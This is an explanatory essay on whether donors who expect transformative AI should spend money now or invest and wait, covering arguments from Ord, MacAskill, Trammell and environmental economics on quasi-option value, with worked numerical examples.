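# Spending Now or Waiting Until a Transformative Technology Is in View

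## The choice between spending now and holding resources

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Anyone who wants to influence how such a technology turns out has to choose what to fund or work on and when to do it. Most of the writing on timing comes from philosophers, economists and charitable funders, and most of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

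Suppose a donor has $100 million and expects a transformative technology within some years, but doesn't know how many. She wants it to go well for the world, has no other use for the money, and must decide how much to spend this year. She could give it all to the best projects she can find today, or keep it all in the stock market until she can see what needs doing. She will probably do something in between, because the best projects can absorb only so much money and each additional dollar tends to achieve less than the last. She therefore needs a spending schedule, and the hard part is deciding how much to spend early.

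Donors in her position are becoming more common. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) described how much money stock market listings by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies could release to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Anthropic has since gone public, as *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) noted in late November.

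### Direct spending, capacity spending and holding

Direct spending pays for work on the problem itself, such as policy work or safety research, including a team's tests of one particular safety technique. Capacity spending builds people, organisations, knowledge or influence that can later be used for whatever matters most. For example, a donor might fund fellowships that bring fifty able people into the field. Holding means keeping resources invested, for instance in an index fund, to spend them later.

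Writers on timing have not always separated saving money from spending it on movement-building. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), a post for the Global Priorities Project, contrasts direct work with creating general-purpose resources, which in his examples range from political influence and advocates for the cause to money. William MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) likewise contrasts direct work with "buck-passing", which covers both saving and movement-building. The grouping makes sense for their purposes, since the saver and the movement-builder are both betting on a later time. But it hides a difference that matters to a donor. She still has the money in an index fund next year and can change her mind about how to use it, whereas money spent on fellowships is gone, and its later value depends on whether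 the fellows stay in the field and do good work.

MacAskill has since used a division much closer to the one above. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, quotes him distinguishing between what a donor would have given to anyway, investing in order to donate more in the coming years, and spending now in ways that make later giving larger, faster and more effective. Carol N replies that ordinary and preparatory giving are hard to tell apart in practice, because a grant to an organisation today also helps it get started and gives the donor practice at picking grants. That seems right, and Ord had allowed for something like it: early research on a specific risk can show whether the risk is credible, make the subject academically respectable and help with fundraising.

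One grant can therefore be both direct spending and capacity spending. To tell which effect she is mainly paying for, the donor can imagine that the safety technique turns out to be useless. If she would still be glad to have funded the team, because its members now know the field and can move to something better, then she was mostly paying for capacity.

The same choice applies to labour. Ord wrote his analysis in terms of labour and treated money as one of the things labour can produce. A thirty-year-old researcher can work on the technology's problems now, spend some years acquiring skills and recruiting colleagues, or earn a high salary and save it. Unlike money, an hour of labour is lost if she does not use it. To hold labour, she has to convert it into something that lasts, such as skill, savings or other people's commitment, so holding labour is nearly the same as building capacity.

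Converting one resource into another also takes time, which matters to people who hold only money. In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*, a podcast interview, the economist Philip Trammell gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The stakes were high, but money could probably not have done much to change the outcome. Presidents and other leaders could change it, and donors cannot buy that kind of power. A donor who arrives at a crisis with $100 million but no trusted advisers, staff or contacts may be unable to use the money to much effect.

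### The argument for waiting and the counter-argument

A donor who waits will know more. Ord describes people as nearsighted about distant problems, and money given years before a problem takes shape may go to the wrong part of it. Her investments will probably have grown, and the time when a grant would make the most difference may be still to come. Trammell finds it a little suspicious that people working on such different causes so often conclude that their own best opportunity cannot wait.

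All of this assumes that when she is ready, good opportunities will still exist and she will be able to see them. Some of the best may never be visible in advance and go to people who were already working nearby, often for some other reason. Others become visible only when it is too late to use them, because an election is over or a government has settled its policy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses opportunities that close early when considering which problems people can safely leave for advanced AI to solve. The 2026 post *we need unhobbled donors* says outright that a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot.

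The argument for waiting is about what a typical dollar can do, and the counter-argument is about particular opportunities, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. The donor could accept that most of her money will do more good later and still think that a few grants this year would do more good than anything she funds afterwards. The disagreement is over how much money those exceptional grants could use and whether anyone can identify them at the time.

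In the early 2010s, people in effective altruism were already arguing about whether to give now or later, though Trammell recalls that they mostly had global poverty in mind and a horizon of about ten years. In 2014 Ord asked which work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) should be done early and which should be done late. MacAskill asked a broader question in a 2019 post, whether the present is the most influential time there will ever be. In 2020 Trammell argued for patient philanthropy, the view that donors should often hold their money for a long time, possibly for generations, before giving it. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates a spending schedule for funders who want artificial general intelligence to go well. The dispute became practical in 2026, when MacAskill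 and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, discussed keeping most philanthropic money for a period of very fast technological progress driven by AI systems that do research. Carol N replied that large donors should give much more of their money sooner.

### What makes a time influential

Much of this debate depends on whether the present is a special time, which MacAskill's 2019 post defines in terms of influence. One time is more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second. The recipient must spend the unit on direct work and may not invest it. (Longtermists care above all about effects on the very long-run future.) In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) restates influence as the amount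 of expected good that one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. Expected good is the average good across possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The ban on investing may look like a technicality, but the definition would be useless without it. If the recipient could invest, an early date would nearly always look at least as good as a later one, since the early recipient could let the money grow and hand a larger sum to the later one. With the ban in place, the growth of money and the quality of opportunities become separate quantities, and the donor can compare them. Let *v*₀ be the expected good that a dollar does if she spends it directly this year, and *v*ₜ the good that a dollar does if she spends it directly in some later year *t*. Let *G* be the number of dollars that one dollar becomes by then, after allowing for the chance that she loses it.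 Holding until year *t* beats direct spending now when

*G* × *v*ₜ > *v*₀.

MacAskill's own figures show how this works. Suppose that the donor's best option today produces 1 unit of good. If a future person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 units or one worth 0.5, the average is 1.25, and she should pass the money on even if it does not grow at all. If the chance of the better option is only 10 per cent, the average falls to 0.65 and she should spend. But now let the money grow by 60 per cent in the meantime. The 0.65 becomes 1.04, and holding wins by a whisker. So this year could be more influential than any later year and holding could still be the right choice. (The formula concerns one extra dollar. A donor who moves $100 million into a small field will use up the best opportunities as she goes, and *v* will fall.)

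Influence in this sense also differs from historical importance. MacAskill observes that the twentieth century could have been more important than the seventeenth and yet have offered a single altruist less influence, because about five times as many people were alive to affect what happened. Similarly, a period of great danger is a good time to spend only if an extra dollar reduces the danger unusually much, which it may not do if governments are already funding everything useful.

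The choice also depends on how much the donor knows. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole human future but was in no position to know it. He calls such a time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could have turned resources into good results only by luck. In another of his examples, a donor has a 60 per cent chance of making the right decision about a unit of resources, and some later person has an 80 per cent chance. If the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth nothing, the donor should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to let the later person decide.

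Access to opportunities matters in the same way. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic may live at the most influential time in history but be unable to reach any of the opportunities that make it influential. MacAskill therefore suggests thinking about particular people at particular times. In the same year, the choice between spending now and waiting can have a different answer for a well-connected foundation than for a donor who has never made a grant.

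### A pivotal century and a pivotal year

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the hinge of history, and that the next few centuries will be humanity's most dangerous and decisive. MacAskill doubts this. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell argues that even if Parfit was right, it does not follow that anyone should spend this year. If influence stayed on a high plateau for the next 400 years, Trammell would still invest, because an altruist in year 350 would have far more to spend and would find opportunities just as good. Wiblin similarly says that if 2057 is the year that matters, people should save in 2020.

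On this view, justifying large spending now would require evidence that this year, or the next ten years or so, is extremely influential compared with the years after it. That is a much more specific claim than most people mean when they call the century pivotal. The moments that look decisive in hindsight were often brief. Trammell and Wiblin mention the drafting of the American constitution and the early church councils that settled whether Christian converts had to be circumcised.

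Trammell thinks that to justify spending now, it would be enough for this century to be the most important of the next ten or so, rather than the most important ever. This is because thieves or governments may take money that sits for centuries, and later trustees may drift away from the donor's purpose.

The same reasoning applies to a donor who expects the technology within fifteen years, but her money has far less time to grow. She may be sure that the period is pivotal without knowing whether its decisive moment, the short stretch when a given effort has an unusually large and lasting effect, will come in year two or year twelve. If she expects it in year twelve, she has a reason to hold. But Trammell's plateau relies mostly on compound growth over centuries. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a sum grows about 26 million times over 350 years, while $100 million grows to only about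 $180 million over twelve. That gain is worth having, but the gap between a good grant and a mediocre one can easily be larger. Unless her investments do extraordinarily well, which MacAskill and Davidson think possible for people who take transformative AI seriously, her decision will depend mainly on how *v*ₜ compares with *v*₀.

Money may also have the most influence over events in a different year from the one in which they are decided. If negotiators in year twelve will need advisers with six years of training, donors would have to start paying for that training by year six, and a donor who saves everything for the negotiations would be too late to fund it.

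## Why later spending can be better aimed

Over a dozen years or so, the growth of a donor's investments matters less than whether each dollar does more good later than it would now. The main reason to expect this is that she will know better where to give. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, compares our position to nearsightedness, because the further away a problem is in time, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what anyone could do about it.

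Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may find that AI was not the most serious risk, or that she worked on a part of it that didn't matter much. Regulating AI research may have been more important than doing it. Mainstream AI researchers may have been about to solve her problem anyway, in which case her work, though sound, made no difference. Or later tools may have made the same work far easier. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee any of this, but he thinks she left more to luck than she had to.

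He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That is a judgement, with no data or model behind it. It is easy to see how such a number could arise, though, because the ways of missing multiply. Suppose that a researcher has an even chance of picking the right risk, an even chance of picking the right part of it, and an even chance that nobody else would have done the work. Her work then counts one time in eight, and if later tools would have doubled her output, she is down to a sixteenth. (Later researchers will pick wrong problems too, so the true ratio would be less extreme.)

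Ord's guess also depends on when he made it. Based on a survey of experts, he placed most of the risk from AI some 25 to 35 years ahead, and a factor of ten at that distance may be a factor of two at five years. He applied the guess only to specific research. In the same passage, he guessed that early work on growing the field, or on pointing it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much as later work. Influence, advocates and money can still go to whatever turns out to matter, so poor foresight does little to reduce their value.

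Of all these effects, the one from better tools is the easiest to calculate. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a half-joking paper from 1999, asked when a scientist with a fixed budget should put off buying a computer. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take *N* months on today's machine then finishes, if the scientist first waits *s* months, after

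*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months.

Waiting shortens this total only if *N* is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. The best plan for a 41-month job is to wait a year and then start, which brings the finish forward by about three months. So even when tools improve quickly and predictably, waiting for them saves time only on long jobs. If tools doubled in usefulness every six months, the threshold would fall to about nine months, and much more research would be worth postponing. But the formula assumes that the new tool speeds up the whole job, and no tool does that for work that depends on officials coming to trust an adviser.

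### Three problems and one budget

Suppose a donor has $30 million and three possible problems to spend it on. Only one will turn out to be real, each is equally likely to be that one, and money spent on the other two achieves nothing. If she spends everything on one problem now, she has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly, so on average $10 million goes to the real problem. If she waits for a signal that identifies the real problem 80 per cent of the time, the average rises to $24 million.

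If there is also a 60 per cent chance that the signal comes too late for her money to do anything, waiting gives 0.4 × $24 million, or $9.6 million, which is slightly less than she would get by guessing. The two plans break even when the chance of being late is about 58 per cent. That threshold is high because she knows so little at the start.

So far we have assumed that every well-aimed dollar does as much good as the last. But the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the thirtieth. Suppose instead that the good she does grows with the square root of her well-aimed money, so that four times the money does twice the good.

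| Plan | Expected well-aimed spending | Expected good, with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on one problem now | $10 million | 1.8 |
| Split evenly across all three now | $10 million | 3.2 |
| Wait, and the signal always comes in time | $24 million | 4.4 |
| Wait, with a 60 per cent chance that it comes too late | $9.6 million | 1.8 |

If she spends early, she now does much better by splitting the money than by betting it all on one problem. Waiting is still better if the signal arrives on time, but its advantage is less than 40 per cent instead of 140 per cent. She should now stop waiting if the chance of a late signal is above about 28 per cent, down from 58 per cent.

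Diminishing returns also make it attractive to spend some of the money now and some later. If the chance that the signal comes too late is 40 per cent, the funder does best to split about $17 million across the three problems now and hold about $13 million until the signal arrives. If the chance is 60 per cent, she should spend everything now.

But other funders can see the signal too. Once everyone knows which problem is real, they will quickly fund it, and her $30 million may come after $300 million from others. A commenter on Ord's essay similarly argued in 2014 that if the amount of safety work is growing, someone who works early does a larger share of the total. The donor therefore gains most from waiting when she expects to learn something that other funders will be slow to notice or act on.

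### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out the general form of this problem in the 1970s, using forests rather than research grants as the example. The two founding papers are Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

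Such planners leave out quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose, for example, that clearing a forest brings 2 units of benefit this decade. In the next decade, the cleared land is equally likely to be worth 10 units or, if the forest turns out to have held something precious, minus 6. The average for the next decade is 2, so clearing now is worth 4 units in all.

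A planner who forgets that she is going to learn something will compare this with leaving the forest alone for a decade and then clearing it, which on average brings her 2. She clears it now. But if she waits and finds out which case she is in, she can clear the forest in the good case and leave it standing in the bad one. That is worth half of 10, or 5, and waiting wins. Quasi-option value is the gap between the 5 that she can expect if she chooses after the news and the 2 that she would expect if she had to choose before it:

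quasi-option value = E[max(clear, keep)] − max(E[clear], E[keep]) = 5 − 2 = 3,

where E stands for the average over the two cases and both choices concern the second decade. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this quantity is never negative, since a planner with more information can always choose what she would have chosen without it.

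This doesn't mean she should always wait. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accused the economist A. Myrick Freeman of confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can easily be negative. If clearing the forest brought 4 units this decade instead of 2, clearing now would be worth 6 and beat waiting, even though the quasi-option value would still be 3.

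A donor cannot get back a dollar she has spent, but a dollar in an index fund can still go to any of the three problems. Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting. If a donor will know no more next year than she does now, waiting won't help her aim her spending better.

The discussion so far has treated acting as the irreversible step. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) examines the opposite case, the "sin of omission", in which waiting is the irreversible step. Nutrients are flowing into a lake and may eventually wipe out the trout. If the authorities control the pollution now and later learn that the lake was in no danger, they can stop. If they wait and the trout disappear, another species may take their place, and the trout may not come back even when the water is clean. Here the chance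 of learning more is a reason to act early, because the authorities can reverse that choice.

The OECD chapter describes climate policy as having both kinds of irreversibility, since nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions or easily undo the warming. A donor is in the same position. She can't take back a bad grant or return to the year when a government was still deciding on its rules. Quasi-option value therefore gives her no general reason to wait, and she has to judge which loss would be larger and harder to repair.

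The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* stresses that reversibility comes in degrees, and this can change whether waiting is better. The three-problem example assumed that late money does nothing. If it did a quarter as much good, waiting would be worth $13.2 million rather than $9.6 million and would again beat guessing. Money spent too soon may not be entirely wasted either, since a team that worked on the wrong problem may be able to move to the right one.

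Economists have not found a typical size for the effect. According to the OECD chapter, a study of Costa Rican forests found that quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values right, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied cost of committing now, rather than learning for another year, was more than three-quarters of what respondents would pay on average. A donor can't take a number from this literature, but she can adopt its practice of asking what exactly she expects to find out, and by when.

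### Whether later people know more

MacAskill also makes an inductive argument from history that later people aim better. Over the centuries, he argues, people in comparable positions have been able to do more and more good with given resources, mostly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so the people to whom we can pass resources will probably have more influence than we do.

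His main comparison is with a well-educated European in 1600, who thought that witches could summon storms, that there were werewolves in Belgium, and that slavery was part of the natural order. This person knew of almost none of the risks to humanity's survival and could have done nothing about them. Nearly anyone today would rather the European had passed his money on than spent it on the long-run future as he saw fit.

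MacAskill grants that the comparison with 1970 is closer, since by then people could have known about some of the risks from new technology. But researchers developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. We still have little idea, for instance, how well civilisation would recover from a very large disaster, or how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. MacAskill does not think this means we should wait for ever, because learning will eventually slow down and every generation that waits leaves a little less future to influence.

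Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, is unconvinced. He points out that MacAskill compares us with earlier people but says little about how those earlier people compared with one another. The evidence for a trend is therefore mostly evidence that we are unusually well placed, and MacAskill elsewhere tells us to be suspicious of such claims. Mogensen also finds the line between direct spending and investment unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment but seems to count shaping the values of one's age as direct spending. Investment can't just mean spending for the sake of later benefits, because nearly everything a longtermist would consider worth funding aims at distant effects.

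His most important objection is that the trend by itself gives no reason to save. If the good one can do by direct spending has risen over the centuries, and the good one can do by investing has risen exactly in step, then the two have always been equal, and the record suggests they are equal now.

The inductive argument concerns only *v* in the formula *G* × *v*ₜ > *v*₀. For *G*, MacAskill separately calculates that money invested at a real return of 5 per cent a year would be worth 17,000 times as much after 200 years. But a fortune set aside in 1600 for the twenty-first century would have had to survive four hundred years of wars, defaults and dishonest trustees. A donor who plans to hold an index fund for ten years faces less danger, and her money will probably at least hold its value. If she knew that *v* would rise over those ten years, she would have a good case for waiting. But a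 trend across centuries is poor evidence about any particular decade, and the best opportunities could easily get worse between 2026 and 2036 even if human knowledge kept growing.

MacAskill has since changed his view of the present. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been sceptical because, on what he calls the outside view, it would be surprising to live at a crucial moment, and progress will probably continue at its recent steady pace. He now puts more trust in people who reason from underlying mechanisms. By his informal count, they did better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five or ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He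 acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly disagree with him.

In that answer he mostly gave up the presumption against living at a special time. He did not take back the claim that later people know more. But the donor might not need to wait as long, because the better-informed person she should pass her money to may be herself in three years rather than a stranger in 2200.

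### Learning by waiting and learning by acting

In the forest and three-problem examples, the news arrives whatever the decision-maker does, but often learning depends on what they do. Fisher and Hanemann's 1985 paper calls learning independent when information comes without the irreversible action, and dependent when only that action produces it. For example, an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed off California, while a biologist can study the medicinal uses of rainforest plants and leave the forest standing.

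Fisher and Hanemann note that the case for acting early is stronger when learning depends on acting. They then ask how much development is needed to get the information. In Freeman's model, any development reveals everything, so the smallest possible trial would be enough. In other cases a small trial reveals little, and the planner may have to develop much of the land before she learns anything useful.

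Safety research involves a lot of dependent learning. A commenter on Ord's essay argued in 2014 that concrete research teaches things that abstract theorising can't, and compared it to software development, where teams try something, see how it works and then decide what to do next. Donors similarly can't tell from a proposal alone whether a new team will do good work, and keeping their money invested for another year won't help them find out. Ord's allowance for early research on specific risks covers some of this learning, though he values such research for the direction it gives to later work.

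Goulder and Mathai (1998), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, modelled how the two kinds of learning affect the best timing of cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. When the knowledge comes from research and development, it is best to shift some cuts from the present to the future. When it comes from experience of making cuts, the effect on timing could go either way, because cuts will be cheaper later but early cuts are needed to gain the experience. In their simulations, the effect on timing was very weak.

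The objection is sound, but it supports only a small amount of early spending. If the donor with $30 million has to put $1 million into each of the three problems to get the signal, one of those millions is certain to be well aimed. She can then spend the remaining $27 million using a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, which adds an expected $21.6 million, for a total of $22.6 million. That is slightly less than the $24 million she could expect if the signal were free, and far more than the $10 million she could expect from guessing. The need to learn by acting therefore justifies a round of trial grants, but it would justify spending most of the money early only if small trials taught very little. That may be true of some institutions, such as a laboratory that needs fifty people before it can do anything interesting.

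How much a donor can learn by waiting also depends on who else is making grants. If other funders are already paying for work on all three problems, she can learn from how their grants turn out without making her own. A small donor can reasonably do this, but the largest funders in a field can't, because if they hold back there may be no grants to watch. They would also miss the practice of making grants. A foundation that has made two hundred grants has probably learned things about judging people that it could not have learned from other foundations' reports.

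### How much aim remains to be gained in 2026

When Ord wrote about nearsightedness, he was considering a technology he expected in a generation. AI is now much closer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he compares artificial general intelligence to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley but can't say exactly when they have walked into it, and he thinks it is already getting misty. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks everyone's range should be similarly broad.

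Researchers no longer have to guess what kind of system to study, as they did in 2014, because they can run experiments on systems that millions of people use. MacAskill's chapter makes the same point about deep learning, whose success showed what form technical safety work should take. The gain from waiting to fund this kind of work must therefore have shrunk. If the donor in the three-problem example could already pick the right problem 60 per cent of the time, spending now would give her $18 million of well-aimed money, compared with $24 million from waiting. She should then wait only if the chance of being late was no more than 25 per cent, whereas the donor guessing at random could accept a chance of up to 58 per cent.

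However, Ord thinks uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is very unlikely to go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. The OECD chapter gives the general rule that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. So a donor who holds her money until she knows the arrival date is making a mistake, even if she has other good reasons to wait.

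A donor who waits can learn much more about the world the technology will arrive in. Ord contrasts arrival in 2028, when the American president and the leading AI companies would probably be the same as today, with arrival in 2035. By then a burst bubble might have wiped out today's leading companies, China might have caught up in chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from regulation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. Grants that depend on today's officials or on one company's current plans could be exactly right if the technology comes soon but badly wrong if it comes late. If it does come late, the donor will have more to learn and more time to learn it.

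Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Donors have one advantage, because a foundation can drop a failed grant programme more quickly than a parliament can repeal a law.

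The number of years ahead may also be the wrong measure of how hard something is to foresee. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill discusses a period in which AI drives at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade. At that rate, the next two years would bring as much technological change as twenty years at the old rate. Nearsightedness could get worse again just as the technology arrived, and research designed for this year's systems could be out of date very quickly. A year of waiting would teach the donor more than a year does now, but her staff and grantees could not think or organise any faster, and she would have less time to use what she had learned.

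A few questions are still barely understood. MacAskill says in the interview that companies are racing to build human-level AI without a picture of a good society that contains both humans and trillions of AI beings, and that he, a moral philosopher, has no clue what one would look like. Several more years of AI progress will not answer this question unless people work on it. Fisher and Hanemann made a similar point about rainforests, that even when a planner can learn without clearing the land, somebody usually has to pay for the research. A donor who holds money because she expects to know more later should check whether anyone is doing the research she expects to learn from, and fund it now if nobody is.

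## What held money can buy later

Even a donor who learns nothing by waiting may do more good later, because she will have more to spend. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell notes that the American stock market has returned over 7 per cent a year after inflation for the past century. At that rate money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred. He uses lower figures in his own work, partly because the American figure comes from a market that survived. Investors in Russian, German or Argentine shares did much worse.

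A larger sum buys no more if the cost of the work has grown at the same rate. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor with $10 billion who could save at least 1.8 million people by giving it today to charities that save a life for at most $5,500. If she invests it at 7 per cent for a century instead, she will have $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is now, and saving a life there costs $7.5 million, she will save fewer than 1.2 million people. In this example, the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than her money grows.

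Bouchard admits that the result is very sensitive to how fast poor countries grow. Trammell doubted in 2020 that costs were rising that quickly. The charity evaluator GiveWell had for a while estimated that its top malaria charity saved a life for about $3,400, and by then it was recommending another at about $2,000.

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that there is no simple model or empirical finding on how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A donor concerned with a transformative technology can therefore see how much her money has grown, but she has to guess how much risk reduction it will buy later.

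### Impatience and interest rates

Trammell generally expects investment returns to exceed the rise in the cost of helping people, because most people are impatient. They would rather have a pleasure this year than next, and they care more about themselves than about their descendants. Suppose that giving someone the same benefit will cost 4 per cent more next year because everyone will be richer. If people also value next year's wellbeing 2 per cent less than this year's, they will lend only at about 6 per cent. A donor who cares equally about both years can then provide about 2 per cent more benefit by investing her money for a year.

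Land prices show the same impatience over longer periods. Trammell says a hundred-year lease costs about 90 per cent as much as buying the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells such a lease therefore gets the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the full price.

Bouchard objected that poor people would rather have the money now, and could invest it themselves if they wanted to. Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the people themselves would like. He added that his argument implies only that giving would probably do more good at some later date, not that donors should wait a hundred years in particular. The argument holds until patient donors control a large share of the funding.

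He makes a similar argument about a donor's share of the world's wealth. Returns on capital have usually exceeded economic growth, as the economist Thomas Piketty famously observed. Wiblin calculates that if the gap is 2 percentage points, an investor's share grows about 52-fold over 200 years. Trammell concludes that a donor would do better to invest first even in a political contest, where her money counts only relative to other people's.

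But an advantage of 2 per cent a year takes a long time to amount to much. It multiplies what a donor can buy by seven over a century, but by only about 1.27 over twelve years. Trammell's argument is also about the cost of raising people's consumption. The salaries of researchers who understand a new technology could easily rise by 20 per cent a year while employers compete to hire them, and his 2 per cent would matter little.

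### Deductions for expropriation, drift and catastrophe

The donor has to subtract from her return the chance that the money never serves its purpose. Trammell looked briefly at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years that had fairly clear aims and were trying to last. He tentatively put their combined rate of expropriation and value drift (gradual departure from the money's original purpose) at half a per cent a year. Some medieval religious orders, for example, drifted from vows of poverty to palaces within two hundred years. He left out family trusts, which have done badly. A man named Holdeen tried to leave a fortune to grow for a thousand years, but his children sued and got the money.

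*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* suggests that institutions' values drift at a rate of about half a per cent a year, because a nation has roughly that chance of ceasing to exist in any year. A commenter replied that many institutions, such as the Catholic Church, survive by changing what they stand for. For individuals the discussion uses a rate of around 10 per cent a year, though one survey found less drift among wealthier people.

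At an annual risk of half a per cent, the donor has a 94 per cent chance of still giving the money as she intended after twelve years. At 10 per cent, she has a 28 per cent chance, and $100 million that grows to $180 million is worth about $51 million to the cause on average. An individual who means to hold money for a decade should therefore worry more about her own failure to follow through than about war or confiscation.

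In their Forethought conversation, MacAskill and Davidson discuss having donors irrevocably hand control to independent foundations with binding constitutions. This stops donors from taking the money back, but the foundations still have to spend it. In Asterisk's July 2026 public discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich criticised donor-advised funds, American accounts that give donors a full tax benefit at once and let them choose charities later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, and the firms that manage them earn fees as long as the money stays in them. Alexander Berger, who heads the funder Coefficient Giving, answered that the average fund pays out about 20 per cent a year. Reich replied that the average hides people who leave their money there for a lifetime.

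The risk of extinction also lowers the value of holding money, since it is useless if humanity dies out before the donor spends it. At 1 per cent a year, this risk lowers the value of holding money for twelve years by about 11 per cent.

Trammell argues that uncertainty about all these rates favours waiting, because gains compound. An even chance of earning nothing or 10 per cent a year is worth, on average, about fifty times as much as a certain 5 per cent after a century, but only about 15 per cent more after twelve years. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, points out that if returns turn out to be very high, the donor and people like her will have a great deal of money, so an extra dollar may do less. Trammell agrees that a model has to allow for this. The effect becomes very important when the money is invested in AI shares.

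### When investors see the decisive moment coming

If everyone knows there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, lenders will want about 1 per cent more interest, because they may not be around to collect. The higher rate makes up for what a donor deducts for the risk of extinction. Trammell thinks the same applies, perhaps to a lesser extent, to other decisive moments. If a world government were about to write its constitution, many groups would borrow to hire lobbyists, and interest rates would be very high. A donor could not conclude that she should spend at once just because the moment was important, since people who wanted the money even more urgently would be paying her high interest to wait.

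This works only if many people see the moment coming and have something to buy. Trammell believes interest rates did not rise much during the Cuban missile crisis because people did not know how dangerous it was. Wiblin doubts they would have risen much even if people had known, since nobody can do much with a fortune in a week.

The donor could therefore look at markets to see whether investors expect a transformative technology soon. MacAskill and Davidson think investors do not yet expect it, or at least that prices do not reflect it. If they are right, ordinary interest rates will not compensate her for waiting through a dangerous decade, but she can buy underpriced shares. Otherwise, AI shares are already fairly priced and she should expect ordinary returns.

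### MacAskill and Davidson's case for holding

In the Forethought conversation about early-stage research, MacAskill and Davidson argue that a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously should expect to multiply her money, plausibly by 10 to 100 times. Over five years, a tenfold gain is 58 per cent a year and a hundredfold gain is 151 per cent. If her money grows tenfold, holding it is better than spending it now as long as a later dollar does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar today. These returns are so high that Trammell's 2 per cent for impatience and half a per cent for drift hardly matter.

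The second part of MacAskill and Davidson's case is that each dollar will also buy more. Once AI systems can replace human workers, a donor can pay for labour without finding and hiring people. Suppose that a year of research costs $200,000 today and AI systems can later do it for $20,000. A dollar that has grown tenfold will then buy a hundred times as much research. MacAskill and Davidson would direct this labour towards fields that they want to advance ahead of other technology, such as biodefence, information security and AI interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). They also mention population ethics and social choice theory, neglected subjects that can be studied mostly by reasoning. MacAskill discussed paying for AI labour again in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a conversation with his colleague Mia Taylor.

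But a hundred times the research would probably do less than a hundred times the good. With the square-root returns of the three-problem example, it would do ten times the good. Everyone else can also buy the cheap labour, and some will do the same research. As thinking gets cheaper, a donor will also spend more of her budget on things AI cannot make more of, such as land or a minister's attention. MacAskill himself worries that scaling up philanthropy may require learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour can speed up.

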